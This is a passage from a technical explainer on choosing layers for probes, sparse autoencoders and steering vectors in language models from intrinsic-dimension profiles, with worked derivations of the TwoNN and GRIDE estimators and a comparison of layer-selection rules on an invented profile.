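# Using intrinsic-dimension profiles to choose layers for probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

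## Layers, interpretability tools and the dimension profile

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by passing text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with eight billion parameters. Researchers who want to study or alter what a model has computed partway through mostly use tools that attach to a single layer. Three of the most common are probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, and each requires choosing a layer. Many people choose one near the middle, while others try every layer and keep the best. Some researchers now propose using the intrinsic dimension of the model's internal states, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which those states vary. This dimension rises and falls with depth, and they propose choosing the layer from that curve.

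### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector for each token of its input, and these vectors together form the residual stream. Each vector begins as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Every layer then updates the stream in two steps. An attention module moves information between tokens, adding to each vector a mixture of what it finds in the others. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that handles each token separately, then reads the result and adds an update of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

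$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added.

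This is why researchers can read or edit activations at any layer. An activation is the value of the stream at one layer for one input. It is a vector of the same width throughout the model, often 4,096 numbers at this size, so a tool built for one layer has the right dimensions for every other layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel in which information persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. The paper also reports hints that some components delete information by writing the negative of what they read. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 therefore enters layer 11 as if layer 10 had written it, and every later layer can respond to it, pass it along or cancel it.

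Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the model's number of layers.

### What each tool needs from a layer

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from one layer's activations. The simplest kind compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries, $w^\top h$, with a threshold. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe can score well whenever a simple boundary separates the positive examples from the negative ones, even if the model doesn't go on to use the property.

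A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and most of the coefficients $f_i(h)$ are zero for any given input. The motive is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units of explanation. The layer must hold activations that break down into useful features, and this is a heavier demand than readability. Barez and colleagues ask of a feature both that it predict the presence of a concept and that changing it change the model's behaviour accordingly. A dictionary can rebuild activations accurately and still be full of features that nobody can interpret, so an SAE has no single score by which one layer is plainly the best.

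A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations at a layer, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + a\,v$, to change what the model outputs. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation over texts that show a concept minus the average over texts that do not. Steering depends on the later layers, which have to turn the added vector into different words. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at a layer where its probes worked about as well as at any other layer. The effect appeared at that layer but was gone a few layers later. When the steering covered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

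These requirements can point to different layers, and sometimes meeting the requirement for one tool doesn't indicate whether a layer suits another. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) put a linear probe on each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Probe accuracy was above 93% at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In a separate demonstration, Billa added a direction towards Paris to prompts whose answer was London. With the direction added at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, the exact middle, changed nothing.

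*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. The best layer for a probe ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 of relative depth, while the best layer for steering stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold gap in steering strength, needs some care because it compares steering at one late layer with steering at four earlier layers at once. In the same experiment, steering a single layer raised an outside classifier's probability of joy by 0.15 at layer 18 and by 0.02 at layer 27, and the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero. It is therefore plausible that steering works better at the earlier layers, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

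Probing and steering also favour different directions within a layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, held the layer fixed and varied the direction. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the plain difference of averages than probing did. A good probe is therefore weak evidence for a good steering vector even at the same layer, and a method that chooses good layers for probes may not do so for sparse autoencoders or steering vectors.

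### Intrinsic dimension and its profile

A curled sheet of paper has intrinsic dimension two, however tightly it curls, because two numbers, one along the sheet and one across it, are enough to locate any point on it. A method that counts linear directions would give three, because the curled sheet extends along all three axes of the room it sits in. Effective rank (RankMe) is a method of this second kind. It measures how many linear directions carry the variance, and it can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension of the same points.

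Each input gives one point in a space with thousands of coordinates. The point is usually the layer's activation at the input's last token, because in causal language models only that token has access to the whole input. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which these points vary locally. It depends on the inputs as well as the layer, so the same layer can have different intrinsic dimensions on encyclopedia text and on questions and answers.

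Estimates of intrinsic dimension are small compared with the vector width. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports most estimates between 5 and 38, in models whose vectors have 768 to 4,096 components. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a highest value across layers of about 19 to 22 in each of six models, or 1–3% of the vector width.

A dimension profile plots the estimate at each layer for the same inputs. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured it in five models of 32 layers each, on 20-token snippets of books, web text and Wikipedia. In four of the models, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 and mostly down again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it was high later, from roughly layer 17 to layer 23. This first substantial rise and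 fall is the first peak, which doesn't include any small bumps in the earliest layers. A valley, or relative minimum, follows it, and then a second peak near the output. The second peak was weaker than the first in every model except OLMo, where it matched the first.

Later papers agree on the first peak but not on the second. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports a mid-layer peak in all the models it covers, but a late one only in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot false answers and found that the late peak was often the higher of the two. Model family is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, because their study and that of Cheng and colleagues both included Llama models with eight billion parameters and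 Mistral models with seven billion. However, Cheng and colleagues used snippets of running text, while Wang, Cao and colleagues used prompts followed by the model's own answers. The models also differed in their fine-tuning, and the teams used different estimators.

The global maximum, the layer with the highest dimension in the model, is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing a layer. Changing the dataset can move it from the middle of the network to near the end. A rule for choosing the peak layer needs to specify which peak to use.

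*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "compression valley", a dip in entropy in the middle layers of models that predict text from left to right. This entropy measures how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions, so it is closely related to effective rank. Skean and colleagues often compute it over the tokens of a single prompt, while a dimension profile uses one point per input. Entropy can therefore fall in the same layers where intrinsic dimension peaks.

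### Three uses of "plateau"

The word "plateau" causes similar trouble, because it has three meanings here and none of them implies another.

A scale plateau is the range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimated dimension of a single layer stays stable. Any such estimate depends on how large a neighbourhood the researcher examines around each point. Noise hides the true dimension in very small neighbourhoods, and curvature distorts the estimate in very large ones.

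A depth plateau is a run of neighbouring layers with nearly equal intrinsic dimension. It shows up in the profile as a flat stretch.

An accuracy plateau is a run of layers where a probe performs about equally well. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), for example, layer 18 was the best for detecting false answers in a Qwen model on one dataset, but layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93 in cross-validation.

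In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, probes for grammar and meaning generally reached top accuracy during the first peak in intrinsic dimension, then stayed about level through later layers while the dimension fell. When accuracy plateaus like this, any rule that picks a layer on the plateau will score well, including one that ignores the activations.

### The question, and what "principled" would mean

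The question is whether choosing a layer at the first peak of the intrinsic-dimension profile, or on a depth plateau beside it, works better than the usual choice of a middle layer and takes less compute than a layer sweep. A layer sweep means applying the tool at every candidate layer and keeping the layer that does best on held-out data.

Defaulting to a middle layer has some basis. Across 32 tasks that use a model's activations as text representations, Skean and colleagues found that some intermediate layer nearly always beat the final layer, and that the best layer was often around mid-depth. But the best layer can vary widely between models. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the best layer for a hallucination probe was at 9% of depth in GPT-2 Small and at 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. How much accuracy the middle layer loses in such cases depends on how flat the accuracy curve is, which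 can't be determined from the best layer's position alone.

Choosing layers by intrinsic dimension would save little time for probes, but considerably more for SAEs and steering vectors if it worked for them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang, Cao and colleagues needed about 10 seconds to compute the dimension at all 32 layers and about 30 seconds to train and validate a probe at every layer, a difference of only 20 seconds. Testing a layer for an SAE requires training a whole dictionary there, and testing a layer for steering requires generating text and judging it.

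Wang, Cao and colleagues ask for a "practical and principled criterion". "Practical" mostly means that the criterion takes few resources to apply. "Principled" is harder to define, but we can split it into two requirements that a rule could fail.

A rule for choosing layers by intrinsic dimension needs, among other things, a reason why dimension would be related to the tool's performance. For a probe, the reason might be that activations that vary in more independent ways keep more properties of the input apart, so a classifier has more information to use. Such a reason is testable if it also predicts where the rule should fail. Steering would need a different reason, because its success depends on what the later layers do with an added vector. For SAEs, the reason would have to explain why more dimensions should mean more useful features and not just a harder reconstruction problem.

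The rule must also choose layers better than relative depth alone does. The first peak usually lies somewhere around the middle of the network, so a rule that finds it would do fairly well even if dimension had no bearing on which layers work best. Billa ran this kind of check on a different predictor of steering success, which is how often the correct token comes out when the model's output step is applied at an intermediate layer. Across five families of tasks, its rank correlation with the steering effect was 0.78. Both quantities grow with depth, however, and the partial correlation with the layer index held constant was 0.51. The two coefficients are of different types, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much depth contributed, but the predictor clearly kept some value beyond depth.

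A rule based on dimension has to pass the same check, and choosing a layer by depth alone can be hard to beat. Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of about 0.44 before running their experiments on three models. In every model, the probe's AUROC at that layer, averaged over their concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's, so a more sophisticated rule could have improved it very little.

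## How to measure a dimension profile

A rule for choosing a layer from the profile can't be more reliable than the profile itself. The procedure is to choose inputs and the token whose activation will represent each one, store that activation at every layer, remove duplicates, estimate the dimension of each layer's points, and repeat the process on fresh inputs. Most of the choices made before estimation change the height of the peak, and some may change its position.

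### Inputs and token position

Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 distinct 20-token sequences, which could break off mid-sentence, from each of three text collections and split each set into five samples of 10,000. They repeated the measurement with 128-token sequences for two of the five models on one collection and got very similar results, so sequence length may not matter much. Novels gave lower dimensions than web text or Wikipedia in all five models, but the peak began at nearly the same layer for all three collections.

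Task prompts can produce different dimension profiles from running text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* used multiple-choice questions. In its Llama models, the dimension of the MLP outputs peaked sharply on questions about cause and effect but had a much flatter profile on science questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt also tended to lower the dimension at the last layer. Someone choosing a layer for a probe on chat transcripts should therefore measure the profile on transcripts in the same format.

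Researchers usually use the last token of each text, which gives one point per text. Some pool tokens from many texts instead. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* used every token position in randomly sampled Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 points per layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, collected 20,000 tokens from held-out text and kept 5,000 at random. They used the same measurement to decide how to divide capacity between the layers of a new model.

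The points can also be all the tokens of a single prompt, which gives each prompt its own profile. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, using prompts cut to 1,024 tokens. They consider estimates reliable for prompts of about 500 tokens or more.

A last-token profile describes how activations vary across texts, while a single-prompt profile describes how they vary across the words of one text. A probe that produces one output per text has to distinguish between texts, so the last-token profile is the natural choice.

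### Storing activations and removing duplicates

Software libraries commonly return the residual stream after each layer, with the embeddings as layer 0, so a 32-layer model gives 33 sets of vectors. Anyone who overlooks the extra set will place the peak one layer off.

Some researchers measure the MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, and the two can have different profiles. In *Geometry of Decision Making*, the dimension of the MLP outputs peaked around mid-depth, while that of the residual stream changed more smoothly and often in one direction. But Cheng and colleagues found a clear peak in the residual stream, so the smoother profile may be specific to multiple-choice prompts. A peak in the MLP outputs is still weak evidence of a peak in the stream, so choosing a layer for a tool that attaches to the stream requires the stream's own profile.

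Duplicates are a problem because the estimators use distances to near neighbours, and an exact copy is at distance zero. Using distinct texts removes most duplicates, but not at layer 0, where texts that end in the same token can have identical vectors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated dimensions of 0.19 and 0.18 at this layer in two models whose later layers reached 14 and 15. They excluded the embeddings from their analysis.

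The embeddings (layer 0) can also make an estimate too high. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* compared TwoNN with an older maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) that uses several neighbours at each point. The two agreed closely from layer 1 onwards, but the MLE was inflated at layer 0, so it is safest to start the profile at layer 1.

### TwoNN

For each point, TwoNN uses the distance $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest. The derivation assumes that the data in this small neighbourhood are spread evenly over a flat patch of dimension $d$.

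The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the radius to the power $d$. Suppose we know $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, so the probability that it lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre is $m^{-d}$. Writing $\mu = r_2/r_1$, this means

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \quad \mu \geq 1.$$

In high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the two neighbours tend to be at nearly the same distance and $\mu$ is close to 1. For $N$ points with independent ratios, the log-likelihood is

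$$\ln L(d) = N \ln d - (d+1)\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i .$$

Its derivative, $N/d - \sum \ln \mu_i$, is zero at

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

Suppose five points have ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.08 and 1.15. Their logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.0198, 0.0770 and 0.1398, which add up to 0.3806. The estimate is 5 / 0.3806, or about 13.1.

This estimate is very uncertain because it uses only five points. Each $\ln \mu$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, so $2d\sum \ln\mu_i$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2N$ degrees of freedom. With ten degrees of freedom, the central 95% of that distribution runs from 3.25 to 20.48. Dividing both ends by 2 × 0.3806 gives a 95% confidence interval for $d$ from 4.3 to 26.9. The formula also overestimates $d$ by a factor of $N/(N-1)$ on average, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 10.5.

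Larger samples mostly solve this problem. The relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 2.4% with 1,800 points, 1.4% with 5,000 and 1% with 10,000. The actual error is somewhat larger, because nearby points share neighbours, so their ratios are not fully independent.

By the same arithmetic, near-duplicates lower the estimate. In a sample of 1,000 points with a true dimension of 13, $\ln \mu$ averages about 0.077. Two points that nearly coincide might each have $\mu = 100$, so each would contribute $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, as much as 60 ordinary points. That pair alone would lower the estimate from 13 to 11.6.

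Wang, Zhang and colleagues guard against such outliers by fitting a line. Since $1 - F(\mu) = \mu^{-d}$, where $F(\mu)$ is the fraction of ratios up to $\mu$, a plot of $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$ should be a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. They discard the largest 10% of ratios before fitting, which is sound as long as $F$ is calculated from the whole sample. Applying $N/\sum\ln\mu_i$ to only the remaining ratios would inflate the estimate by about a third.

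### GRIDE and the scale plateau

TwoNN uses only the smallest possible neighbourhoods, where noise distorts the estimate most. Noise spreads points in all directions, so the estimate is too high when the neighbourhoods are no larger than the noise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) describes two remedies. One is to apply TwoNN to random subsets of the data, which increases the distance between neighbours but discards the other points. The other is GRIDE, which keeps every point and uses more distant neighbours.

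GRIDE uses the ratio $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$ of the distances to neighbours number $2k$ and $k$. The derivation extends the one for TwoNN. Given $r_{2k}$, the $2k-1$ closer points are spread evenly through the ball of that radius. The share of the ball's volume that lies within $r_k$ is $u = \mu^{-d}$, and it behaves like the middle value of $2k-1$ uniform random numbers, which has density $u^{k-1}(1-u)^{k-1}/B(k,k)$. Here $B$ is the beta function, which acts as a normalising constant. Rewriting this in terms of $\mu$ gives

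$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(k,k)}\;\mu^{-(kd+1)}\,\big(1-\mu^{-d}\big)^{k-1},$$

and the log-likelihood for $N$ points is

$$\ln L(d) = N\ln d + (k-1)\sum_i \ln\big(1-\mu_i^{-d}\big) - (kd+1)\sum_i \ln\mu_i - N\ln B(k,k).$$

At $k = 1$ the second term vanishes and $B(1,1) = 1$, so the log-likelihood reduces to that of TwoNN. This case is a good test of a GRIDE implementation. The log-likelihood printed in *Geometry of Decision Making* fails it, because it has a plus sign where the paper's own density requires a minus. For larger $k$ there is no simple formula for the maximum, so finding it requires numerical optimization.

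Larger neighbourhoods also reduce the error in the estimate from each point. The relative error from a single ratio is about 18% at $k=32$, compared with 100% at $k=1$. The improvement is smaller over a whole sample because larger neighbourhoods overlap much more.

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) tests an estimator that combines distances with angles on 24 simulated shapes of known dimension, with added noise equal to 40% of the typical distance between neighbours. Replacing the estimator's nearest-neighbour ratio with GRIDE's reduced its average error from 27.7% to 17.6%.

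To find the scale plateau, a researcher computes the estimate at $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on for several layers, and plots it against $k$. The plateau is the range of $k$ where the curve is roughly flat. Cheng and colleagues chose $k$ by eye from such plots. They used one value for all the layers of a given model and text collection, which is sensible because a change of scale between layers could otherwise look like a change of dimension. For ordinary text they chose values from 16 to 128, most often 32. Halving or doubling $k$ hardly changed the shapes of the profiles.

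The right $k$ depends on the sample size. At $k=32$, GRIDE uses distances out to the 64th neighbour. That is 0.6% of a sample of 10,000 but 6% of a 1,024-token prompt, where the neighbourhood may no longer be flat or uniformly dense. Viswanathan and colleagues used a "range scaling" of 4, which is the rank of the further neighbour, so $k=2$. They also estimated that the density around a typical token stays constant out to about 20 neighbours.

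They also checked the straight-line plot for one prompt. The ratios fitted a line at $k=1$ but not at $k=2$, so they concluded that a more sophisticated test was needed. The poor fit at $k=2$ is not evidence against GRIDE, because its density predicts a straight line only at $k=1$. A suitable test for larger $k$ is whether the values of $\mu^{-\hat d}$ follow the beta distribution above.

### Why effective rank gives a different answer

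Effective rank is easier to compute, and it is tempting to use it as a substitute. It takes the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix of activations, divides each by their sum to get $p_i$, and computes

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, this equals $m$.

Consider the curve

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \ldots,\ \cos 10t,\ \sin 10t).$$

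One number, $t$, locates any point on the curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. When $t$ is spread evenly over a full circle, the 20 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective rank is 20. TwoNN estimates the intrinsic dimension correctly with enough data. With 10,000 random values of $t$, the points are about 0.01 apart along the curve, whose radius of curvature is about 2.4, so each neighbourhood is almost a straight line and the estimate is close to 1.

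Effective rank can also be lower than intrinsic dimension. A flat strip 100 units long and 1 unit wide has intrinsic dimension 2, but its effective rank is only 1.06 because nearly all the variance lies along its length. The two profiles can therefore peak at different layers.

### Errors that more data won't remove

Estimates based on neighbour distances tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, because any realistic sample is then so sparse that even the nearest neighbours are far apart. This lowers the estimates more at the peak than in the layers around it, so the peak looks flatter than it is. If this is the only error, the peak shouldn't move, since a layer with a higher dimension still gets a higher estimate.

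It is more worrying that some inputs may produce much longer activation vectors than others. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number has no effect, because every estimator here depends on ratios of distances, but uneven lengths can distort the estimate. Huang and colleagues simulated data of dimension 70 with this kind of variation, and an established estimator that combines distances and angles returned 22.8. After they divided out the lengths, it returned 71.9. If the spread of lengths changes from layer to layer, it could plausibly shift a peak in the profile. Their tests on real networks used image models, so the size of the effect in language models is unclear.

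A rising profile also doesn't prove that the underlying dimension is rising. Huang and colleagues cite a result by Schulte and Rügamer that a map which stretches distances by at most a bounded factor cannot raise the dimension of a set of points, under two standard definitions. Nearest-neighbour estimates can still rise, because the map changes the ratios between distances. This argument applies only partly to last-token activations, because attention makes the last token's vector at one layer depend on other tokens as well as on its own vector at the previous layer. Still, it is safer to use the profile to compare layers than to treat it as a literal count of degrees of freedom.

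The absolute values also depend on the estimator. In the six models studied in *Latent Semantic Manifolds*, the highest TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension were about 19 to 22, while the corresponding MLE estimates were 23 to 30.

### Where the peak falls

The table shows how much the set-ups differ.

| Study | What one point is | Points per estimate | Estimator | Where the dimension was high |
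|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of a 20-token snippet | 10,000 | GRIDE, $k$ from 16 to 128 | About 0.2 to 0.6 of depth in four models, 0.5 to 0.7 in OPT |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | A token from anywhere in a text | 5,000 | TwoNN | Peaks at 0.58 and 0.56 of depth |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds* | A token from anywhere in a passage | About 1,800 | TwoNN, MLE | Middle layers |
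| Viswanathan and colleagues | A token of one prompt | 1,024 | Mainly GRIDE, $k=2$ | Early to middle layers |
| *Geometry of Decision Making* | Last token of a multiple-choice question | One per question | MLE, TwoNN, GRIDE | Around mid-depth for MLP outputs |

The model clearly matters, since OPT peaked later than the other four models under the same procedure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found a later peak than most. A quarter of the way through their two models, the dimension was only about 40% of its highest value, whereas four of Cheng and colleagues' models had already entered their high phase by that depth. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small networks in each layer. They also pooled tokens from all positions and used the smallest neighbourhoods. Any of these differences could explain the later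 peak, but their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

Their figures also show how flat the top of a profile can be. In the larger model, which has 16 layers, the estimate was 15.00 at layer 9 and 14.85 at layer 10. This 1% difference is less than the standard error of a single estimate from 5,000 points, so one sample isn't enough to reliably identify the peak layer. In a separate training run of a same-sized model, the peak was at layer 11 after 2,000 steps and at layer 10 from 4,000 to 20,000 steps.

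Results on shuffled text show how much the choice of points matters. Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of each text collection before cutting it into snippets, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. The dimension then stayed low at every layer. When Viswanathan and colleagues instead shuffled the tokens within each prompt, the peak rose. In Llama 3 8B, which both teams studied, the peak rose on average over 2,244 prompts. For a single prompt, it grew as the shuffling became more thorough.

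Viswanathan and colleagues also measured last tokens across short snippets from their own prompts, again in Llama. This time the ordinary text had the more prominent peak, as in Cheng and colleagues' results, so the difference isn't due to the model or the texts.

The explanation for tokens within one prompt is plausible. The words of a coherent text share a subject, which makes their activations more alike, and shuffling weakens this similarity. The explanation for last tokens is less convincing. It attributes their high dimension to different texts having little meaning in common, but shuffled texts presumably have even less in common, and their last-token activations have a lower dimension. Perhaps a model can simply work out less from shuffled text, so its last-token activations have fewer ways to differ.

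The peak's position may be more stable than its height. For one prompt in OPT, Viswanathan and colleagues found the peak at around layer 20, which is within the high-dimensional phase that Cheng and colleagues found using last tokens.

### Checks before using a profile

The easiest check is to repeat the measurement on fresh samples. With five separate samples, as in Cheng and colleagues' procedure, a researcher can see how often each layer has the highest estimated dimension. If the peak moves between neighbouring layers, the result is a range of layers, and any rule that needs a single layer will select it partly by chance.

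The peak should also stay at the same layer when $k$ is halved and doubled at a fixed sample size. Estimates at layers without a scale plateau depend on an arbitrary choice of $k$, so a peak among those layers is not trustworthy.

A second estimator should put the peak at about the same depth, even if its values are higher or lower. Agreement between TwoNN, GRIDE and the MLE is only moderately reassuring, because all three use neighbour distances and assume locally even density. An estimator that uses the shape of the neighbourhood is a stronger test. Viswanathan and colleagues included one, expected simplex skewness, and got results qualitatively similar to GRIDE's.

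Finally, the researcher should shuffle the text and measure again. A last-token peak should shrink sharply, while a peak measured over the tokens of one prompt should grow. It is best to use the same $k$ for both versions. Cheng and colleagues did not always do this, and for Llama on novels they used 32 for ordinary text and 128 for shuffled text. If a last-token peak survives shuffling at the same $k$, it probably comes from word frequencies or the model's architecture rather than from anything the model has computed about the text.

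## Rules that turn a profile into a layer, and the reasons given for them

A dimension profile gives one number per layer, so choosing a layer from it requires a rule. This section defines five rules: take the global maximum, the first effective peak, the end of the first peak, the valley, or any layer on a depth plateau. Applied to the same profile, these rules can lead to layers near opposite ends of the model, as the following invented profile for a 16-layer model shows.

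| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 17 |

The profile has a small bump at layer 2, a first peak at layer 7, a valley at layer 12 and a late peak at layer 15.

### Five rules on one profile

The global-maximum rule selects layer 15, at a relative depth of 0.94. It needs no settings, and Wang, Cao and colleagues included it in their comparison because earlier work had linked high intrinsic dimension to good performance on other tasks. But a modest drop in the estimate at this late peak, from 24 to 21, would move the choice to layer 7, half the model away.

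Wang, Cao and colleagues designed the first effective peak to avoid this problem. Simply taking the first local maximum would often select a meaningless early bump, so they added a look-ahead window of $w$ layers. Writing $d_\ell$ for the dimension at layer $\ell$ and $L$ for the number of layers, the rule works as follows:

1. List every layer whose dimension is higher than that of both its neighbours.
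2. Take these candidates in order, starting with the shallowest. For a candidate at layer $\ell$, the window ends at layer $e = \min(\ell + w, L)$.
3. Discard the candidate if $d_\ell < d_e$ and also $d_{\ell+1} < d_{\ell+2} < \cdots < d_e$.
4. Choose the first candidate that survives. If none does, choose the shallowest.

The candidates in the invented profile are layers 2, 7 and 15. With $w = 4$, the window for layer 2 ends at layer 6. The rule discards layer 2 because layer 6 has a higher dimension (19 against 9) and the dimension rises at every step from layer 3 to layer 6. The window for layer 7 ends at layer 11, where the dimension has fallen to 13, so layer 7 passes and the rule selects it.

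With $w = 7$, the window for layer 2 ends at layer 9. The dimension there is 18, still twice that of layer 2, but it falls from 22 to 21 within the window. This fall interrupts the rise, so the condition does not rule out layer 2, and the rule chooses it even though most people would dismiss that bump on sight. Under this condition, the rule chooses layer 7 for any $w$ from 2 to 5, and layer 2 for $w = 1$ and every $w$ from 6 upwards.

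This is odd, because a longer look-ahead should catch more false peaks. The paper's description in words is simpler than its formula, and says only that the rule filters out early peaks followed by higher values within the window. Taken literally, that version would choose layer 7 for any $w$ from 2 to 7, and layer 15 from $w = 8$ upwards. The two versions therefore choose different layers at $w = 7$, the value Wang, Cao and colleagues used for most of their models. They have released their code, so anyone reproducing their choices can check which version it implements.

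A window of 7 is too long for a 16-layer model. They used 7 for models with 28 or 32 layers and 3 for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, and $w = 3$ gives layer 7 here. But the condition as printed can also fail in a deeper model, whenever the first peak comes fewer than $w$ layers after the early bump. They report that their results hardly changed over a wide range of $w$, so such bumps may have been rare in the profiles they measured.

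Cheng and colleagues end the first peak at the closest inflection point after the maximum, where the curve stops falling more and more steeply and begins to level out. With one value per layer, this is where the second difference, $d_{\ell+1} - 2d_\ell + d_{\ell-1}$, changes from negative to positive. In the example, it is −2 at layer 8, 0 at layer 9 and +1 at layer 10, so the peak ends at layer 9. To find the start, they work back from the maximum to the last layer they reach with a dimension at least as high as at the end, which is layer 6 in the example.

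They used these boundaries to mark out the peak, not to choose a layer for a tool. Choosing a layer by the inflection point is sensitive to noise because the inflection point depends on three estimates. If errors at neighbouring layers were independent, the standard error of the second difference at layer 9 would be about 0.44 with 10,000 points and 1.04 with 1,800. In the smaller sample, the inflection could easily appear one layer earlier or later. Using the same inputs at every layer probably cancels some of this error.

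The valley is layer 12. It is easy to find once the first peak is known, but a mistake about that peak also puts the valley in the wrong place. For example, taking layer 2 as the first peak would put the valley at layer 3.

Identifying a depth plateau requires a tolerance for "nearly equal". With a tolerance of 5%, the only plateau is layers 7 and 8, but with 10%, layers 11 to 13 form a second, longer plateau that contains the valley. A second plateau like this will be common, because a smooth curve is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum. The rule "any layer on a depth plateau" is therefore too vague to use, and a workable version has to specify the plateau beside the first peak.

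| Rule | Layer chosen | Relative depth | What else someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global maximum | 15 | 0.94 | Nothing |
| First effective peak, $w$ from 2 to 5 | 7 | 0.44 | The window |
| First effective peak, $w = 1$ or at least 6 | 2 | 0.13 | The window |
| End of the first peak | 9 | 0.56 | Which peak is first |
| Valley | 12 | 0.75 | Which peak is first |
| Depth plateau beside the first peak | 7 or 8 | 0.44 or 0.50 | The tolerance |

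The middle layer of this model is layer 8, one layer from both the first peak and the end of that peak. On a profile like this, testing either rule against a fixed middle layer would compare neighbouring layers and would probably show little difference.

### What happens during the first peak

The main reason for preferring the first peak comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues. They tested five next-token prediction models with between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B). They used text from BookCorpus (novels), the Pile (a mixture that includes web pages, code and research papers) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia).

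The peak develops during training, and untrained models don't have one. Across Pythia's published training checkpoints, the dimension grew at every layer and the profile became more sharply peaked. The versions of Pythia with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters had similar profiles, with a higher peak in the larger one.

Cheng and colleagues then asked whether the peak marks a change in what the activations represent. They used a measure called information imbalance, which compares the neighbours of each text at two layers, A and B. For each of $N$ texts, they found its nearest neighbour at layer A and then looked up that neighbour's rank by distance at layer B. Writing $r_i^B$ for this rank, the information imbalance is

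$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^B .$$

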